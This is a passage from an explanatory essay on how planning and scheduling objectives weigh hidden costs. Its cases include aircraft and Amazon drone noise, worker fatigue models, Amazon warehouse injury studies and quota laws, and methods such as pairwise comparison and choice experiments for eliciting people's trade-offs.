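The FAA then reconvened a working group that it had formed while planning the routes. The group looked at alternatives, but reducing noise was not among its stated objectives. The city, which the FAA kept out of the meetings, proposed flying the old routes with the new satellite guidance, which it claimed would cost airlines only $700,000 a year more in fuel. The airport handled about 1,200 aircraft a day, according to The Durango Herald, so the extra fuel would cost about $1.60 per flight. The city also claimed that the new routes had exposed 40,000 more residents to noise loud enough to disrupt speech. On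 those figures, the FAA had declined a change that would have cost airlines $17.50 a year for each of those residents.

The court didn't test either figure, and the city had an incentive to understate the cost of quiet. But even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be under $100 a year for each person affected, which is a small price for being able to hold a conversation outdoors. The plan was below the FAA's noise threshold, so the FAA left quiet out of the comparison, probably without ever deciding that it was worth so little.

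In August 2017 the court ruled two to one for the city and the historic neighbourhoods. The majority held that the FAA had been arbitrary in assuming that nobody would object, after dealing mainly with a junior airport employee who had warned that he couldn't speak for the city. It didn't hold that the flights were too loud. The dissenting judge thought the city and the neighbourhoods had sued too late, and gave no view on the noise.

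The ruling threw out all the new routes, an outcome neither side wanted in the end. The city and the FAA agreed to ask for a narrower order that would give "immediate noise relief" without disrupting the rest of the system (FAA, 2018). In February 2018 the D.C. Circuit, in *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Michael P. Huerta* (2018), limited its decision to departure routes. That spring the FAA moved westbound departures back to roughly where they were before 2014. The FAA could have compared these routes with the new ones before it published either, but residents had to wait three and a half years for them.

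### Amazon's drones in Richardson

Amazon opened a drone hub in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, in December 2025. The drones weigh up to 83 pounds when loaded and deliver parcels of up to five pounds within 7.5 miles. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision*, which covers 22 such hubs in Texas, allows for up to 1,000 deliveries a day from each. It puts the day-night average noise from passing drones at no more than 43 dB where only one hub operates.

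People who live near the hub describe the noise quite differently. Scott Bratcher, who lives less than half a mile away, compared the sound to a beehive in CBS News' *Amazon drone delivery service drawing noise complaints from Richardson residents*. Another resident, Stephanie Puri, logged 52 drones overhead on what she called a slow day, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon’s Delivery Drones Are Driving This Texas Suburb Crazy*. Juliet Macur, who covered the dispute for the New York Times, said in KERA News' *Richardson residents are getting Amazon packages faster with drone deliveries* (2026) that she had thought people were overreacting until she went and listened.

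Both accounts can be accurate. An FAA filing for another hub, reported by DroneXL (2026), puts the sound exposure level of Amazon's drone at 63.7 dB when it cruises at 200 feet. By the formula above, Puri's 52 drones produce a day-night average level of about 31 dB. If all 1,000 deliveries went out and back over one house, that house would get 2,000 flights a day and a level of about 47 dB. So cruising flights from this hub can't break the 65 dB limit however Amazon arranges the routes, which means the limit doesn't help choose between plans.

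The drone is loudest during delivery. The same filing gives 92.1 dB at 25 feet, equal in sound energy to nearly 700 drones cruising overhead. A planner that minimised the day-night average level would therefore prioritise reducing delivery noise, even though customers have requested the deliveries and the complaints in Richardson are mostly about overflights.

Residents also complain that the flights are concentrated over some homes. In its assessment, the FAA expected flights to spread evenly over the area. But Scott Ricamore, another resident, told CBS News that some households get hundreds of flights a day while a neighbour across the street may get none.

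Near one of the 22 hubs, the combined noise of the hub and deliveries reaches 57.3 dB on a strip of residential land. This is well below the FAA's threshold, but if people respond to drones as they do to airliners, the FAA's own survey implies that between a fifth and a half of the residents there would be highly annoyed. The survey can't be used to estimate annoyance under the flight paths, where the FAA expects at most 43 dB from a single hub, because it excluded anyone exposed to less than 50 dB.

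#### What Amazon's 1% measures

Amazon told CBS News that noise accounts for "fewer than 1%" of the inquiries its customer service gets about Prime Air, its drone service. FOX 4's *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones* gave the figure as a share of complaints, which would be a much stronger claim because an inquiry can be about anything, including a late parcel or a refund.

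Suppose the service gets 10,000 inquiries in a year and 90 are about noise. The share is 0.9%, and all 90 could come from households under the same route. If the service then doubles in size and gets 20,000 inquiries, 150 of them about noise, the share falls to 0.75% even though there are 60 more noise complaints.

Most people who contact customer service about a delivery are customers. Someone who never orders may not think to report drone noise to Amazon's customer service. The City of Richardson's *Drone Delivery* page explains how to do this online, by choosing "Something Else" and then "Amazon Drone Delivery". So the count of complaints can include people who never order but have drones flying over them, if they find the form. It leaves out people who complain to the FAA or the city instead, and people who go indoors without complaining.

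In the month the hub opened, Amazon told the Dallas Observer that it had logged no official complaints. But residents began complaining to the city shortly after the service started, according to DroneLife (2026).

Raw complaint counts can also overstate how many people are bothered by noise. Eli Dourado and Raymond Russell (2016) found in *Airport Noise NIMBYism* that 78% of a year's complaints about Washington's Reagan National Airport came from one house. Amazon's figure does suggest that noise seldom bothers its customers enough to make them write in. To learn about everyone else, Amazon or the city could send something like the FAA's questionnaire to a random sample of addresses near the hub and compare the answers with existing flight logs. Some residents have bought antennas to keep their own logs.

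#### What changed, and who could change it

Amazon responded in February 2026 by raising outbound flights from 200 feet to an average of 225, sending some of them over a commercial area first, and reducing flights over a greenway. Its representative told the city council in March that there was "more work to do", according to Community Impact.

The extra 25 feet can't have made much difference. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so going from 200 to 225 feet takes about 1 dB off the loudest moment, which most people would barely notice. Nikki Anderson, who lives under one of the routes, told FOX 4 that at 300 feet the drones "probably wouldn't even bother us". Going from 200 to 300 feet would take off about 3.5 dB, which is noticeable but not dramatic, so perhaps part of what bothers her is seeing a large machine so low. Flying higher is the main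 remedy for now, because a quieter drone would need new hardware that Amazon doesn't expect soon (Community Impact, 2026).

Rerouting drones reduced noise for some people but increased it for others, or just moved it to another part of the same property. According to Entrepreneur, when Kristi Graham complained about drones flying over her backyard, Amazon moved them over her front door.

Richardson's officials can't order a different route, because only the FAA controls airspace. But Community Impact (2025) reported six months before the hub opened that the city could limit its ground operations, including flight hours. By September 2026, residents were asking for shorter hours, and Macur told KERA News that officials were saying they had a binding agreement with Amazon and could do nothing. The city should have settled the hours before the council approved the site.

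The FAA's assessment of all 22 Texas hubs drew only 11 submissions from the public, according to *Appendix F Public Comments*. Comments closed on 1 October 2025, two months before people in Richardson first heard deliveries from the new hub. In July 2026 the agency published a nationwide finding of no significant impact in its *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment* (2026).

### What quieter flying costs

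Whether a planner spreads flights out or concentrates them on one route depends on how its objective adds up noise, which a designer could easily overlook. Decibels are logarithmic, so each extra flight over a street raises its average level by less than the one before. The second flight of the day raises it by 3 dB, and the hundredth by 0.04 dB. A planner that minimises the sum of every street's decibels will therefore tend to send the next flight where the last 99 went, because that adds almost nothing to the total.

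If the objective adds up sound energy instead, this bias disappears, but the noise still may not be shared fairly. A hundred flights over one street score the same as ten flights over each of ten similar streets. To spread the burden, the designer has to add something to the objective, such as a penalty that grows faster than the number of flights or a cap for each household.

Spreading flights out also has a geometric limit, because every flight has to leave the hub and come back. At full capacity, Richardson's 2,000 daily flights would cross a circle half a mile from the hub, about 16,600 feet around. Even if they were spread evenly around that circle, nearly 100 a day would pass within 400 feet of every house on it. Five miles out, the number would be below ten. Clever routing can therefore do rather little for Bratcher, though it can help distant houses a lot.

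With a cap of 50 flights a day within 400 feet of any house on that circle, the hub could make about 520 deliveries a day instead of 1,000. Amazon could recover some of the lost deliveries by sending more flights out over shops and offices, where no cap would apply, and letting them fan out once they were higher, but those flights would be longer. These figures depend on where the houses are and on the choice of 400 feet, but for any hub in a residential area, a cap restricts the operator most in the places where people most want one.

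Curfews are cruder and much easier to check. Richardson's drones fly from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., although the FAA's assessment allowed for flights until 10 p.m. If orders were spread evenly through the day, stopping at 8 p.m. would lose two of the fifteen hours, or 13% of deliveries. The real loss is probably different, because people order more at some times than at others and will wait until morning for some things. The day-night average level provides no reason to stop at 8 p.m., since its penalty begins at 10 p.m. The European version also adds 5 dB in the evening, so a planner using it would give evening noise extra weight.

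Sydney's airport has combined these methods since the 1990s. It has a curfew from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., a cap of 80 take-offs and landings an hour, and a plan that rotates runways so that different suburbs get some relief. Airlines have long argued that the cap wastes capacity. The cap seems to have lasted because residents can easily tell whether the airport keeps to it.

Flying above roads is another option, since traffic may mask some of the noise and fewer people live directly underneath, but it can greatly reduce the drones' range. *Drone Deployment Optimization for Direct Delivery with Time Windows and Battery Replacements* (2022) compared straight flights with flights that followed the road network. At about 15 miles an hour, 82 of 126 delivery locations fell out of range when the drones kept to the roads. The longer trips also used more energy, and the operator needed more drones to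 make the same deliveries on time. Amazon's drone is several times faster and flies on wings between stops, so its losses might be smaller, but it too would have to make many turns.

Noise-aware routing weighs noise against cost on every flight in search of cheaper detours. *Noise-Aware Fleet Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility with Alternative Flight Paths* (Chen, Kronqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a fleet of electric aircraft carrying passengers between landing sites. The planner's objective is the sum of flight costs, departure delays, and noise multiplied by the number of people underneath. It chooses each aircraft's route, height and departure time together, because a quiet detour can bring an aircraft too close to another or make it late for its next passenger.

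In a simulation of Stockholm, giving the planner four possible routes between each pair of landing sites instead of one cut modelled noise exposure by 15.14%. The combined score, in which lower is better, fell by 6.71%. Adding more than four routes helped little, which is encouraging for operators because they would need approval for only a handful. The gain for residents is modest. If the model's exposure is proportional to sound energy, a 15% cut spread evenly over the city would lower the level on each street by about 0.7 dB, too little to hear. The change is worthwhile only if it moves many flights away from particular places, and a citywide total can't show whether it does.

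The 6.71% also depends on the weight the objective gives to noise, which Chen and colleagues assumed rather than measured. The planner would take longer detours if the weight were heavier. With a weight of zero, it would use the extra routes only to save money and time, as most route planners on the ground do now.

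## Putting fatigue into the objective

Tiredness, like noise, has a weight of zero unless somebody adds it to the objective. Warehouse software counts items per hour. Shop scheduling software counts wages and checks that enough staff are on the floor. If a sales assistant closes the shop at ten at night and opens it at six the next morning, the program counts the same wages as if she had a day off in between.

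Some of the harm from fatigue reaches the employer later, as mistakes, absences and injury claims, but usually in a different budget. The worker and her family bear much of the rest. To include this harm in the objective, a designer needs a *fatigue model*, a formula that predicts tiredness or strain from hours, timing, pace and rest.

### From time awake to sleep debt

Most models of sleepiness are based on one that Alexander Borbély published in 1982. Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Simon Folkard adapted it for shift work. In the simplest form of their version, alertness is the sum of two numbers, S and C, on a scale where 14 is wide awake and anything below 7 means a real risk of dozing off.

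S falls with time awake:

S = 2.4 + (S₀ − 2.4) × e^(−0.0353 × hours awake)

S₀ is the level on waking, about 14 after a full night. S drops to 11.2 after eight hours awake and to 8.1 after twenty.

C follows the body clock, however long the person has been up:

C = 2.5 × cos(2π(t − 16.8) / 24)

Here t is the time of day in hours. The clock adds 2.5 points shortly before 5 p.m. and subtracts 2.5 shortly before 5 a.m.

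A warehouse worker who gets up at 7 a.m. has a score of 13.4 at 3 p.m. and 5.9 if she is still working at 3 a.m. the next day. The body clock accounts for about 60% of that drop, so a rule that counts only hours would miss most of it.

Sleep brings S back towards a ceiling of 14.3, quickly at first and then more slowly. Eight hours restores it to about 14, and five hours to about 13.4. The simple model doesn't account for sleep debt building up over many nights, because it predicts that someone who sleeps five hours a night for two weeks will wake with S at about 13.4 every morning. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues kept healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 days. Lapses of attention kept increasing in the two short-sleep groups, and by the end the six-hour group did about as badly as people who had missed a whole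 night of sleep.

Later models therefore add sleep debt as a third component. Steven Hursh's model, developed for the US military, treats it as a reservoir that holds 2,880 units when full and loses 30 each waking hour. If a night's sleep doesn't replace what the day used, the reservoir starts the next day lower.

### From tiredness to harm

A fatigue score is useful only if it corresponds to something people care about, such as injuries. Folkard and David Lombardi (2006) combined earlier studies and estimated that the risk of injury per hour was 13% higher on ten-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones, and about 28% higher on twelve-hour shifts. By that estimate, a twelve-hour shift produces about 1.9 times as many injuries as an eight-hour shift, though it is only 1.5 times as long. Risk also rises over successive nights. Folkard and Philip Tucker (2003) estimated that it was 36% higher on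 the fourth night shift in a row than on the first.

Pace is similar, but its effect depends on what people are lifting. Three hundred envelopes an hour may be tolerable when three hundred bags of cat litter would not be. Sean Gallagher and John Heberger (2013) reviewed studies of strains and found that repetition raised the risk only modestly when the work took little force, but steeply when it took a lot.

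Because harm rises faster than the burden, averages understate the harm. Two workers who each lack two hours' sleep have the same average shortfall as a pair in which one lacks four hours and the other none, but the second pair is probably at greater risk.

### Two rosters with the same hours

Suppose two workers cover an early shift (6 a.m. to 2 p.m.) and a late shift (2 p.m. to 10 p.m.), Monday to Friday, for two weeks. They swap shifts every day on one roster and only at the weekend on the other. Either way, each works five early and five late shifts, 80 hours in all, for the same pay. A program that counts only wages and coverage scores the two rosters equally.

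Assume that each worker sleeps eight hours before a late shift, seven before an early one, and only five when an early shift follows a late one. Sleep debt is the number of hours short of eight, added up through the week and cleared at the weekend. For the worker who starts with an early shift, it looks like this:

| Roster | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
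| Daily swap | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Weekend swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The other worker has the same two weeks in reverse order. Since both rosters contain the same shifts, time awake and the body clock contribute equally, and the whole difference is sleep debt. The daily swap scores 2.3 times as high on the simple sum. If harm rises with the square of the debt, it scores 173 against 55, or 3.1 times as high. (The real gap is probably smaller, because tired people sleep longer when they get the chance.)

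These rosters cost the same, so any weight on rest above zero selects the weekend swap, and the designer doesn't need to know how much rest is worth. The size of the weight matters only when a roster with more rest costs more.

### How airlines schedule crews

Airlines face that harder case every month. Their software first generates *pairings*, which are sequences of flights that start and end at a crew's home base. It then picks the cheapest set of pairings that gives every flight exactly one crew. A further step assigns the pairings to individual pilots.

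The law limits what the software may choose. Under American rules in force since January 2014, a two-pilot crew that starts between 7 a.m. and noon may be on duty for up to 14 hours if it makes only one or two flights. The limit is nine hours for a crew that starts between midnight and 4 a.m. Pilots must have ten hours off beforehand, including the chance to sleep for eight hours without interruption. Cargo pilots get just as tired, but their aircraft carry few people, and the FAA exempted cargo airlines because it estimated that the costs of including them would exceed the benefits.

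As with other limits, the cheapest roster often just complies. Some airlines therefore add predicted fatigue to the objective, so that the software minimises:

cost + weight × fatigue

The legal limits still apply, but designers can add fatigue to the objective using a model such as the Boeing Alertness Model, which the scheduling firm Jeppesen developed with Boeing. They can also count only the time a pilot spends below some level of alertness. Otherwise the software might accept one dangerous night in return for many mornings when pilots are slightly more alert.

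At a workshop in Seattle in 2002, modellers compared seven fatigue models with laboratory results. Van Dongen's summary (2004) reports that the models predicted the effects of a missed night of sleep fairly well but predicted the effects of many short nights in a row poorly, which is a serious weakness for anyone planning a month's work.

Hursh and colleagues (2006) took about 400 railway accidents caused by human error and 1,000 with other causes, and fed the crews' work schedules for the previous 30 days into a model that predicts performance. Accidents from human error became more likely as predicted performance fell, and were about 65% more likely than chance at the lowest scores. Other accidents showed no such pattern, which is good evidence that the model detects fatigue and not just something else about night trains.

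Michael Ingre and colleagues (2014) had 136 aircrew rate their own sleepiness on phones and tablets. The ratings tracked the predictions of Åkerstedt and Folkard's model, and the fit improved when the researchers adjusted the model's body clock for morning and evening types. This shows that the model predicts how sleepy crews feel, but airline crashes are too rare for a test like the railway one.

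### Pace and injury in Amazon's warehouses

Sleepiness models provide little information about backs and shoulders. Amazon's own staff worked on that problem, and *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes the results. The majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), under Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote the report. They interviewed 135 workers but received only 285 documents from Amazon, and had to piece together much of the story.

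Around 2021, an internal team called Project Elderwand studied workers who take items from shelves that robots bring to them. The team estimated that workers should pick no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their lower backs, but the average worker picked 2,398. It proposed software that would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast until they had taken a break, and estimated that keeping to the limit would cut the risk of strains by 19.1%.

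That estimate may be too high. Going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is itself a 19.1% cut, so the team seems to have assumed that injuries fall in proportion to items. But the team also estimated that each extra 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which would make the reduction in risk only about 4%.

The cost of the limit is easier to work out. Amazon puts average compensation for its full-time operations staff at a little over $30 an hour, so picking an item costs about 12.5 cents at the average pace and 15.5 cents at the limit. The extra three cents an item, plus the cost of more space and hiring, may or may not be worth paying to reduce back injuries, but it is small enough to justify a proper trial.

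Amazon didn't adopt the limit. In its response to the report, Amazon says a pilot showed that forced breaks were ineffective. But according to the Senate HELP Committee, the team wrote in its own paper that the trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries, and an Amazon witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit. The pilot is therefore evidence against the software, but it provides little evidence on whether the limit would reduce injuries.

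#### The dispute over Project Soteria

A larger study, Project Soteria, began in 2020. That March, Amazon stopped writing up its slowest workers and allowed unlimited unpaid leave. Soteria's analysts concluded that both changes reduced injuries. They also found that at some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. The analysts asked to keep the pause on write-ups and to test more generous time off. Senior managers refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity".

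The team then made the objective the highest picking rate that kept the likelihood of injury below a threshold. Under this objective, anything that makes the work safer is a reason to speed it up. The solution was 341 items an hour instead of 282, with no more injuries than before. It required full staffing, about seven times as much unpaid time off and far more write-ups. The committee found no sign that Amazon had adopted it.

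In 2022 Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves arrived. Managers asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. It found the opposite relationship, with workers who averaged 250 items an hour having nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

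But a worker whose shoulder hurts slows down before she reports it, and Core AI acknowledged that its data could reflect this. It also didn't have the targets people were working to. Soteria's result on write-ups has a similar weakness, since the same worker might get a write-up for slowness and only then report her injury. The pandemic also changed many other things in March 2020. The pilot would have provided much better evidence than either analysis by slowing the shelves at some sites and not others, but Core AI advised against it and Amazon cancelled it.

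In its response, Amazon also says that deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen, because it now keeps stock closer to customers. This is plausible, but it concerns how far parcels travel, not how fast people work. Amazon also cites a Washington state judge who heard six weeks of testimony and threw out the state's safety citations, ruling that the state hadn't shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling was upheld on appeal, and it carries some weight because the judge heard both sides, which the Senate's staff largely could not do.

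Independent research suggests that robots change the kinds of injuries warehouse workers suffer. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared robotic and conventional Amazon warehouses, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), the robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more less-severe ones, such as strains. The researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase.

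#### What the injury figures show

Amazon's injury rate has fallen, but in 2024 its warehouses still had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Serious injuries are those that led the person to miss work or move to lighter duties. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, bases these rates on figures that employers report to the federal safety regulator.

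How much Amazon's injury rate has improved depends heavily on the starting year. Amazon reports that recordable injuries in the United States, meaning those that need more than first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. The Strategic Organizing Center puts the 2023 rate at 6.5 per 100 workers, which implies about 9 in 2019. But the rate had already fallen to 6.6 in 2020, the year Amazon paused write-ups, so nearly all the improvement came in that one year. Amazon resumed write-ups in October 2020, and the rate rose to 7.9 in 2021. This pattern fits Soteria's conclusion, although the pandemic could also explain it.

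The type of injury has changed too. Between 2020 and 2024, injuries that kept people off work fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers, while those that put them on lighter duties rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Counting only the injuries that kept people off work would make the company look much safer in 2024 than in 2020.

Yearly averages also hide increases in injuries during the busiest weeks. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. These are counts, so extra staff and overtime may explain part of the increase.

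Amazon says its recordable incident rate in American warehousing fell by another 16% in 2025, though its rate of injuries that led to lost work time was flat. According to the latest figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of injuries and illnesses across all American warehousing fell by 5.5% to 72,800.

#### Laws on work quotas

Seven states now regulate warehouse quotas, starting with California in 2021. Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues, lawyers who advise employers, list New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon as the next four. Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026, and Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* describes Rhode Island as the newest addition. In February, an Illinois legislator introduced a similar bill (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5567*, 2026).

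The laws mainly require disclosure. Rhode Island's, for instance, entitles workers to a written description of their tasks and quotas, according to 94HJY's *Governor McKee Ceremonially Signs Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026). Connecticut's goes further and bars quotas that cut into meal periods or toilet visits, measure output over less than a whole working day, or are based solely on ranking workers against each other, according to the National Law Review's *Connecticut Enacts New Workplace Standards Applicable to Warehouse Workers* (2026).

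The last two rules deal with flaws in an objective. An hourly quota doesn't let someone slow down for an hour and catch up later, as a daily one does. Ranking is worse, because however fast a team works, 5% of its members are always the slowest 5%. Amazon told the Senate committee that it uses that threshold for write-ups. In 2020 a write-up also required a rate below half the expected one, but the committee couldn't establish whether this still applied. Connecticut's restrictions don't cap the number of items, however, so an exhausting quota can be legal if it leaves time for lunch and the toilet.

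Enforcement has been patchy. California fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses (Associated Press, *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers*, 2024). New York caps penalties at $3,000 for each repeat violation, and its labour department opened an investigation of Amazon's Staten Island warehouse in November 2026 (Irizarry Aponte, *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*). One worker there complained that supervisors asked for 150 units an hour while managers wrote to each other that 250 was the "new normal". Amazon says it complies with the law and doesn't use fixed quotas. If the expected rate depends on what the team achieves, workers may never get it in writing.

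### When rest costs nothing

The best evidence that better schedules can pay for themselves comes from an experiment at the clothing chain Gap. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reported the randomised experiment, which covered 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen stores changed how they scheduled staff, and the other nine served as a comparison. The experiment ran for ten months, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler.

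The changes described in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* were fairly ordinary. Shifts had standard start and end times, and some staff kept the same shifts from week to week. Workers could swap shifts through an app, and the researchers' plan included money for extra shifts when a store was short-staffed.

Sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, which together made the stores 5.1% more productive. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* summarises these results from the journal *Management Science* and attributes them to greater effort and less lateness. Bauld (2018) had earlier reported a 7% rise in median sales. With only 28 stores, any single figure is uncertain, and the later, smaller one is safer to rely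 on.

Workers rated their sleep 6–8% better, according to the *Stable Scheduling Health Outcomes Executive Summary* (2019). The evidence on stress was mixed. The staff knew their schedules had changed, so some of the improvement in self-rated sleep could come from being pleased with the change. The summary also notes that the experiment made schedules only modestly more stable, so the results can't show whether much more stability would bring further benefits.

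Until a plan reaches the trade-off curve, rest and efficiency can both improve. Gap's stores apparently hadn't reached it. The researchers traced much of the instability to head office's short-notice changes to promotions and deliveries, which benefited nobody.

Amazon may have passed up a similar opportunity. According to the Senate HELP Committee, a 2021 trial at one Washington warehouse moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift. Strains fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above its starting level. One warehouse over three months isn't much evidence, but a manager who judged the trial on its first few weeks would have stopped it before the picking rate recovered.

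On the trade-off curve, more rest means fewer items or more staff, and someone has to pay for that. The Elderwand limit may be an example. Even then, more rest can look more expensive to the employer than it is for everyone combined, because the employer doesn't pay the whole cost of an injured back.

### People the model doesn't fit

Every fatigue model describes a typical person. When Van Dongen and colleagues (2004) kept the same people awake on separate occasions, stable differences between individuals explained about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the variation, depending on the test. A limit set for the average worker is therefore too loose for some people and stricter than others need.

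Fitting the model to each person would be more accurate, but it gives the employer a list of who tires easily. The cheapest way to reduce injuries might then be to stop hiring those people. Amazon's ergonomics handbook defines ergonomics as "fitting the task to the human", but Core AI's theory of frailty implies fitting the human to the task. Setting the limit to protect the more vulnerable workers avoids creating such a list, but reduces output somewhat.

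Measuring strain can also mean more surveillance, from wristbands that record movement to cameras that detect drooping eyelids, but employers often don't need these devices. A sleepiness model can run on the roster alone, and Project Elderwand used item counts that Amazon already collected. How the employer uses the data matters more, because the same count can trigger a rest or a write-up, and workers who expect a write-up will try to hide how tired they are. An employer can reduce that fear by analysing strain by job and shift and keeping individual readings away from managers.

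Some workers will object to a planner that penalises every long shift. Many people like twelve-hour shifts because they get more days off and make fewer trips to work. The penalty could take away a free day that a nurse or a warehouse worker values more than an easier evening. Four long shifts may also be no more tiring than six short ones, since fatigue builds up over consecutive days as well.

Workers' preference for long shifts deserves weight, with some caution. In Van Dongen's two-week experiment, people on short sleep soon stopped feeling much sleepier while their performance kept getting worse, so a worker's sense that she is coping isn't reliable. She may also take the long shift only because she needs the money, so her choice wouldn't show what she would otherwise prefer. And a tired pilot or forklift driver endangers people who didn't choose the shift.

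A scheduler can allow for all this without imposing one pattern on everyone. It can offer several rosters, show the predicted fatigue for each, and let people swap shifts, as Gap's staff did, while blocking any swap that leaves someone only eight hours between closing the shop and opening it.

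## Asking people what they would trade

The planner for electric aircraft over Stockholm needed a weight on noise, and its designers assumed one. A scheduler that minimises cost plus fatigue needs a weight on fatigue. Rather than assume a weight, designers could ask the people who hear the aircraft or work the shifts, but few people could say offhand how many dollars a quiet evening is worth. Elicitation methods replace that question with easier ones. A practitioner would usually start with conversation, which reveals values nobody had listed, and then use methods that produce numbers.

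### What interviews found at Wikipedia

A questionnaire can measure only the values its author has thought of. The designers of a route planner would probably not think to ask how long a neighbour waits to leave her driveway. Open interviews let people raise such concerns themselves.

For *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people about ORES, a service that predicted whether a change to a Wikipedia article was damaging. Other software used the predictions to pick out edits for volunteers to check. The interviewees included editors, programmers, outside researchers and staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. The research team expected these groups to have different priorities and was surprised to find no obvious conflict. The groups broadly agreed that ORES should save volunteers work, leave final decisions to people, suit different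 ways of working, encourage newcomers and underrepresented editors, and help establish trust.

But these values conflicted. Wikipedia's tools can undo a bad edit in seconds, which saves work, but a newcomer who meant well may give up when her contribution is removed so quickly. One programmer suggested waiting longer before undoing edits made in good faith, since at worst somebody might see a syntax error for a day.

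Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, had already made one such trade-off. ORES would have made more accurate predictions if it had also used the warnings an editor had received, but he left them out because he didn't want to look at "rap sheets". He estimated that judging the edit and not the person in this way almost doubled the number of edits volunteers had to review.

The same editor wants both less work and a fair hearing for newcomers, which a designer who gave each group its own weights would have missed. The sample was small and included few newcomers, and Halfaker was both a co-author and an interviewee, though he took no part in the analysis. When the team posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum, editors agreed with the five values. The team couldn't learn from the interviews how much of one value editors would trade for another, such as how many hours of reviewing it is worth to keep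 one newcomer.

### Ranking and pairwise comparison

Ranking is the simplest step towards putting numbers on preferences. A town could ask residents to rank four flight plans. This works for a short list, but it doesn't show how strongly residents prefer one plan to another. Ranking abstract values is even less useful to a planner, because a person who ranks quiet above cheap delivery might pay one dollar for quiet or fifty.

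In a *pairwise comparison*, people see two options at a time and pick one. Each choice is easy, and a few dozen of them can reveal which features matter most to a person. A common way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of choosing A over B = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

If A has a score of 3 and B has a score of 1, the model predicts that 75% of people will choose A.

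*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used this model to set priorities between patients. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood or tissue type can swap donors with one another. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and ordinary software picks one more or less arbitrarily.

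The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should and should not count. The facts people most often said should count were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then each compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs, choosing who should get the kidney. The patients were either 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of her comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 6%.

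The adapted software still finds the largest possible number of transplants first, then uses the scores to choose among the sets of swaps that reach that number. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But although the scores only broke ties, the most favoured kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured when they were used. Almost all of the change affected pairs that were already hard to match, in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, because these pairs were most often in a tie.

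This design treats the number of transplants as a limit and considers fairness only within it. Freedman and colleagues had good reason to stop there, because they never asked anyone to choose between, say, two young patients and three old ones. That choice couldn't be inferred from the scores either. The top patient scored 1.00 and the same patient with cancer scored 0.24, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the first. But a Bradley–Terry score reflects how many people agree, so the scores don't show that saving her is worth four times as much. If everyone had the same very slight preference for her, the gap would be enormous.

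The size of the gaps between scores hardly matters for breaking ties. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the software matched almost the same patients. The gaps would matter a lot for a route planner that has to decide whether saving two minutes of driving justifies waking a household.

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. The participants were online workers who had no medical advice, and the researchers would want patients, donors and surgeons involved. They do not judge whether heavy drinkers ought to wait longer.

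### Choice experiments

To get a weight in usable units, the options have to include something people would give up. In a *choice experiment*, people choose between plans that differ in several features, one of which is usually money. Market researchers use much the same method and call it conjoint analysis.

Suppose residents under a drone route choose between plans that differ in the number of flights overhead and in a monthly charge to each household. A statistician could describe each plan by a score:

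score = (noise coefficient × flights per day) + (cost coefficient × dollars per month)

The chance that a resident chooses plan A over plan B is then 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with scores built from the features of each plan. Software finds the two coefficients that best fit the residents' choices, and the weight is one divided by the other:

weight on noise = noise coefficient / cost coefficient

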